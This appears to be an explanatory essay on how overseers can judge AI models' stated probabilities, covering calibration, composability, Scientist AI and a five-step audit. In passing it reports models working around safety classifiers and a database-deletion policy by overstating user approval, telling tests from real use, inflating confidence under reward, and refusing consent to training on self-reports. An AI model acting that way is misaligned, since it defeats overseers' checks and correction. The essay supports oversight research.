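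This repair works only for the kind of case the error rates came from. In the study by Sánchez described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% both on a chart quiz and on financial documents. Its error rate was 2.9% on the charts, so skipping review would have cost about 0.6 per answer. On the documents its error rate was 17.1%, so skipping review would have cost 3.4. Some of those errors were the grader's, but even if half of them were, the cost would be 1.7 and review would still be worthwhile. A model's calibration can also vary within one task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was highly capable of supporting literature review but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

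An overseer needs relatively few labelled answers to detect percentages that are badly wrong. If 60 randomly chosen answers marked 96% contain no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5%, because a 5% error rate would produce no mistakes in 60 answers less than one time in twenty. Distinguishing an error rate of 4% from one of 6% would take several hundred labelled answers.

### Why calibrated numbers may not combine

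Suppose a model carries out a task in ten steps and is 95% sure of each, and its percentages are perfectly calibrated. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole task is right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the only possible error is a misunderstanding that spoils every step, the chance is 95%. If at most one step can go wrong, it is 50%. To narrow this range, the overseer has to ask the model how likely each step is to be right given that the earlier ones were, and the answers have to be consistent with its other percentages.

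Small inconsistencies can accumulate over a long argument. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves a limit on how much. Suppose each conclusion follows from the previous one and one new premise, the model's doubt about each new premise is at most $\epsilon$, and its percentage for each conclusion is at most $\delta$ lower than logic allows. If its doubt about the starting claim is $d$, its doubt about the conclusion after $n$ steps is at most

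$$d + n(\epsilon + \delta).$$

With ten steps and $d$ and $\epsilon$ both at 1%, a coherent model must give the final conclusion at least 89%. If each step can be off by one percentage point, the minimum drops to 79%.

Agreement between models raises a similar problem. If three models each state 80% based on independent evidence, and the claim's prior probability was 50%, the combined odds are 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or a probability of 98.5%. If all three learned the same mistake from the same source, the second and third models add no evidence. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* criticizes an Anthropic evaluation on these grounds. The models that judged Claude came largely from the same family as Claude, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

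### Scientist AI

Some proposals for safe AI depend on combining probabilities. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part would propose theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighting each theory by its probability. One suggested use is to estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high.

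Applying a limit on the chance of harm consistently requires probabilities to be composable, meaning that the system can combine them by the usual rules and get a number that means the same as a direct answer. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing harm if theory A is right and a 21% chance if theory B is right, and the theories have probabilities of 75% and 25%. The overall chance of harm is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 21% = 6%. If the system answered 4% when asked directly, and the limit were 5%, it would allow the action based on the direct answer but block it based on the calculation.

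The gap between 4% and 6% is 0.43 in log-odds. In Potash's study, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was nearly that large, while GPT-6.1 Sol's was about a fifth as large. But Potash excluded probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a sensible limit on the probability of serious harm would be close to 0, so these averages may not apply there.

These results don't show that LawZero's proposal will fail, because they come from ordinary language models and LawZero wants to build something different. They do suggest a test for the proposed system. Even if it passes, composable probabilities could all be wrong together, for instance if the correct theory were missing from the list.

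### Coherent components in an incoherent system

A system built from several models can be incoherent even if each model is coherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four models judged which sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about one sector (infrastructure, model labs, applications or everything else) without knowing about the others. Their percentages added up to 250% instead of 100%, but no model had contradicted itself, since each had answered only one question.

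Kotawala proves that whenever a logical rule links one component's questions to another's, the components can each give coherent answers that together break the rule.

To see how often this happens, Kotawala used 469 sets of linked questions about future events. Four models answered each set, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Kotawala then chose a model at random to supply the answer to each question. Doing this four times per set produced 1,876 mixtures, and any incoherence in them had to come from the mixing. It appeared in 94% of the mixtures for competing alternatives, 66% of those for a claim and its denial, and 33% of those for two claims and their conjunction.

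Some disagreement is unsurprising because different models know different things. But when Kotawala replaced the four models with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the incoherence remained, depending on the type of question. A stronger group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was incoherent in 97.8% of the mixtures for competing alternatives, though the average error was 39% smaller. The 97.8% includes tiny errors, but in 43% of cases the distance to the nearest coherent set was above 0.05, which for four alternatives would typically mean a total more than 10 percentage points from 100%.

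Telling the models about the problem helped only partly. On 20 sets of alternatives, Kotawala showed each model the other outcomes, the rule that the total must be 100%, and the other models' answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298. Correcting the percentages with arithmetic is more reliable. For the four sectors, subtracting 37.5 points from each percentage brings the total to 100%, as long as none becomes negative. An overseer could also have every model answer every question and average the results, since an average of coherent sets is coherent, but with four models this requires four times as many answers.

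Both methods work only if someone has noticed that the questions are linked, and neither shows which model was wrong. The benefit also depends on how the percentages are used. The repair improved the typical payoff by about 12% per bet for a bettor who divided money in proportion to the percentages, but by less than 1% for bettors whose strategy already corrected the inconsistency. Kotawala assigned most of the questions at random, so these tests are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in systems that companies use.

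### Reports on the model's own conduct

An overseer might also ask a model how likely it is to have broken an instruction, or how likely the conversation is to be a test. Someone can usually find out the answer, because logs record what the model did and whoever set up the conversation knows its purpose. The model's percentages can therefore be right or wrong, just as they can for trivia questions, but they are harder to check.

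Serious misconduct is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and some related ones made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. If a model stated a 1% chance of such behaviour after every task, its number would be at least a hundred times too high. An overseer might have to examine more than 10,000 tasks to find a single real case.

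A model could also report its conduct honestly and be mistaken. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a task in which a policy stopped the model from deleting rows in a database. The model considered handing the job back to the user, then used a workaround. A tool that translates the model's internal activations into short descriptions suggested that, just before acting, the model believed the user had approved the deletion, although the conversation contained no such approval. The translations may be imperfect, but if this one was right, a low stated chance of having broken an instruction would have been an accurate report of a false belief, and making the model more honest would not have corrected that belief.

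The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 in simulated research settings, and Anthropic reports its findings. The model mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8% of the time in one evaluation and 2.8% in another. These figures are how often the model raised the subject, not probabilities it stated. They also understate how well it could distinguish tests from ordinary use. When the testers showed it real data from ordinary use alongside synthetic copies and asked it to tell them apart, it was right 95% of the time.

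Like AUROC, that 95% describes only the order of two cases. The right percentage for a single conversation also depends on how common tests are. Suppose a conversation contains a clue that is 19 times as likely in a test as in ordinary use. If half of all conversations are tests, the probability that this one is a test is 95%. If only one in a thousand conversations is a test, the probability is about 2%. A model that learned accurate percentages from an even mix of tests and ordinary conversations would therefore give percentages that are far too high in ordinary use. The question might also be a clue, because few ordinary users ask a model whether it is in a test.

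### Claims about consciousness

Anthropic also asks its models about their own nature. The Hans India's *Claude Opus 4.6 Raises Eyebrows by Suggesting It Might Be Conscious* quotes a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model gives itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious. Later cards cover moral patienthood, which means having experiences or interests that matter morally. *Section 5*, an online summary of the welfare assessment, gives a range of 5–40% for Claude Mythos Preview.

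| Model | Claim | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It is conscious | 15–20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It is a moral patient | 5–40% |
| Claude Mythos 5, automated interviews | It is a moral patient | 24% on average |
| Claude Opus 5, automated interviews | It is a moral patient | 41% on average |
| Claude Opus 5, after reading documents about itself | It is a moral patient | 15–35% |

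*Claude Opus 4.6 is Driven* quotes two estimates that the model gave together: "maybe a 30% chance" that it was a rebranded Sonnet, another line of Claude models, and "maybe a 15% chance" that it was conscious. Anthropic knows whether the model is a rebranded Sonnet, but there is no agreed test for whether it is conscious, and there may never be one. Without one, the 15% can't be compared with how often such claims are true. An experimenter could still measure how often the model says it is conscious, but that would only describe its answers.

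An overseer can still test the credence reading. If the model gives 15% to being conscious, it should give 85% to not being conscious when asked in a separate conversation. It should also give about the same number when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. The rewording needs care because near-synonyms can express different claims. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness* reports the 15–20% as the probability of being "sentient". Some philosophers reserve this word for the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, which a conscious being might lack.

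The rise from 24% to 41% shows how much a stated percentage can depend on a definition. Anthropic attributes the rise to Opus 5's greater willingness to think that something could be a moral patient without being conscious. Suppose, using inputs invented to match the averages, that two models each give a 20% chance that they are conscious and a 95% chance that they are moral patients if they are. One gives a 6% chance that it is a moral patient if it is not conscious, and the other gives 27.5%. By the law of total probability, their overall answers are about 24% and 41%. The difference comes entirely from their views on ethics, so an overseer who took the higher number as a sign of consciousness would be misreading it.

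The drop to 15–35% is harder to interpret. Before those interviews, Opus 5 had read internal documents, technical papers and a draft of its own card, and it could ask a researcher questions. Some of this might have been real evidence. But it had also seen the card for Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that it may have anchored on that model's answers. Mowshowitz suspects the same in *Claude Opus 5*. Showing the model the same documents with the earlier percentages removed or changed could distinguish between the two explanations.

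Other answers of this kind have depended heavily on context. *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported subjective experience in 0–2% of control conversations and in 100% of conversations where the prompt directed the models' attention to themselves. Internal measures also depend on context. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos* that internal measures of emotion in Mythos 5 showed more joy and less fear when the question began with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team.

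Anthropic found that 96.9% of Opus 5's responses included a statement that its self-reports are unreliable because it can't introspect well, and 74.1% included a statement that it might be answering positively only because it was trained to. But these disclaimers are also self-reports. Anthropic suspects that the statement about training comes from discussions of the problem in the training data, and doesn't count it as evidence that training has distorted the answers.

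People draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. Mowshowitz prefers higher ones, arguing that models have reasons to report being conscious whether or not they are, so a low number suggests that something in their training stopped them. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if it had been trained on how to answer them. On either view, the percentage reflects training more than consciousness. According to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, the philosopher Robert Long thinks the questions are still worth asking, partly because the answers may become more meaningful as models become more capable.

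For now, an overseer has no good reason to use such a percentage as the probability when calculating whether a precaution is justified. This won't matter if a 1% chance of moral patienthood would be enough to justify the precaution, because every number in the table then leads to the same decision. If it would take a 30% chance, the decision would depend on which interview the overseer happened to read, so the overseer needs another basis for it.

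### When the percentage earns a reward

A stated percentage can stop being useful when decisions depend on it. Suppose a company accepts a model's answers only if the model gives them at least 95%, and later trains the model to produce more answers like the accepted ones. This training rewards high percentages whether or not the answers are right.

Say the model initially marks 600 answers at 98%, of which 12 are wrong, and 400 at 70%, of which 120 are wrong. The cut-off accepts the 600, with an error rate of 2%. If the model learns to write 98% every time, the cut-off accepts all 1,000, with an error rate of 13.2%. The model is as good at the task as before, but the company can no longer tell which answers to check. This can happen without the model intending it, because training makes the accepted numbers more common.

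The same thing can happen on a smaller scale without training. If software regenerates a rejected answer until the percentage is high enough, and a wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts.

An overseer can reward the stated percentage with a proper scoring rule, but this works only if no other reward depends on that number. Under the squared penalty described earlier, if an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.1825 for stating 95%. A bonus of 0.03 for reaching the 95% cut-off would outweigh the difference of 0.0225. With that bonus, the model would do best to state 95% for every answer with between about a 78% and a 95% chance of being right. The overseer therefore has to keep the score that trains the percentage separate from rewards for acceptance.

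An overseer can also compare the percentages with outcomes that weren't used in training. The sample has to include answers that passed the cut-off, because staff who check only the answers below 95% will never see the mistakes above it. In the example, a random sample of 60 accepted answers would contain about one mistake before the change and about eight after it.

Rewarding a model for coherence instead of accuracy can make it coherent but uninformative. In one experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, models trained only to avoid guaranteed losses became far more consistent about claims and their denials, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term solved this in the smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent but also almost maximally confident on most questions. These results are for token probabilities,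 but stated percentages could fail in the same way.

Neither reply is available for claims about consciousness. These claims have no outcome to score, so rewarding a particular percentage can only teach a model to write that percentage. Opus 5 said in at least two of three long interviews that it would not consent to training aimed directly at its self-reports, and Anthropic reports a similar refusal from Mythos 5.1. Whatever weight those refusals deserve, such training would also destroy any information the reports contain, which gives an overseer a separate reason to avoid it.

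### A short audit

An overseer can check how a model's percentages can be used in five steps, the first four of which need no answer key. An overseer who wants only a cut-off could go straight to the fifth, because percentages that fail the earlier steps may still be calibrated on one kind of case.

1. **Reword the question.** Ask it in several ways that mean the same, in separate conversations, and add irrelevant details to some of them. If the answers range from 90% to 98%, a single answer can't support a decision that turns on 95%. An average over several wordings might.
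2. **Negate the claim.** Ask about the denial in a conversation where the model can't see its earlier answer. If the model gives 80% to both, it may be agreeing with whatever it reads.
3. **Partition the possibilities.** List three or more alternatives of which exactly one is true, choose a question on which the model is unsure, and ask about each alternative separately. A total near 150% for three evenly matched alternatives suggests a two-sided agreement scale, and the overseer shouldn't put such numbers into a calculation.
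4. **Vary the stakes.** Change the cost of a mistake in the prompt and ask for both a percentage and a decision. The decision should change when the cost crosses the threshold that the percentage implies, and the percentage should stay where it was. If the percentage falls as mistakes become more expensive, it is partly measuring willingness to commit.
5. **Compare with labelled outcomes.** Use a random sample of the same kind of case, include answers on both sides of the cut-off, and repeat the comparison when the model, the prompt or the task changes. If only the order is right, use the numbers to decide what to review first. For a claim that nobody can check, this step is impossible, and passing the other four shows that the percentages are consistent but not that they are accurate.
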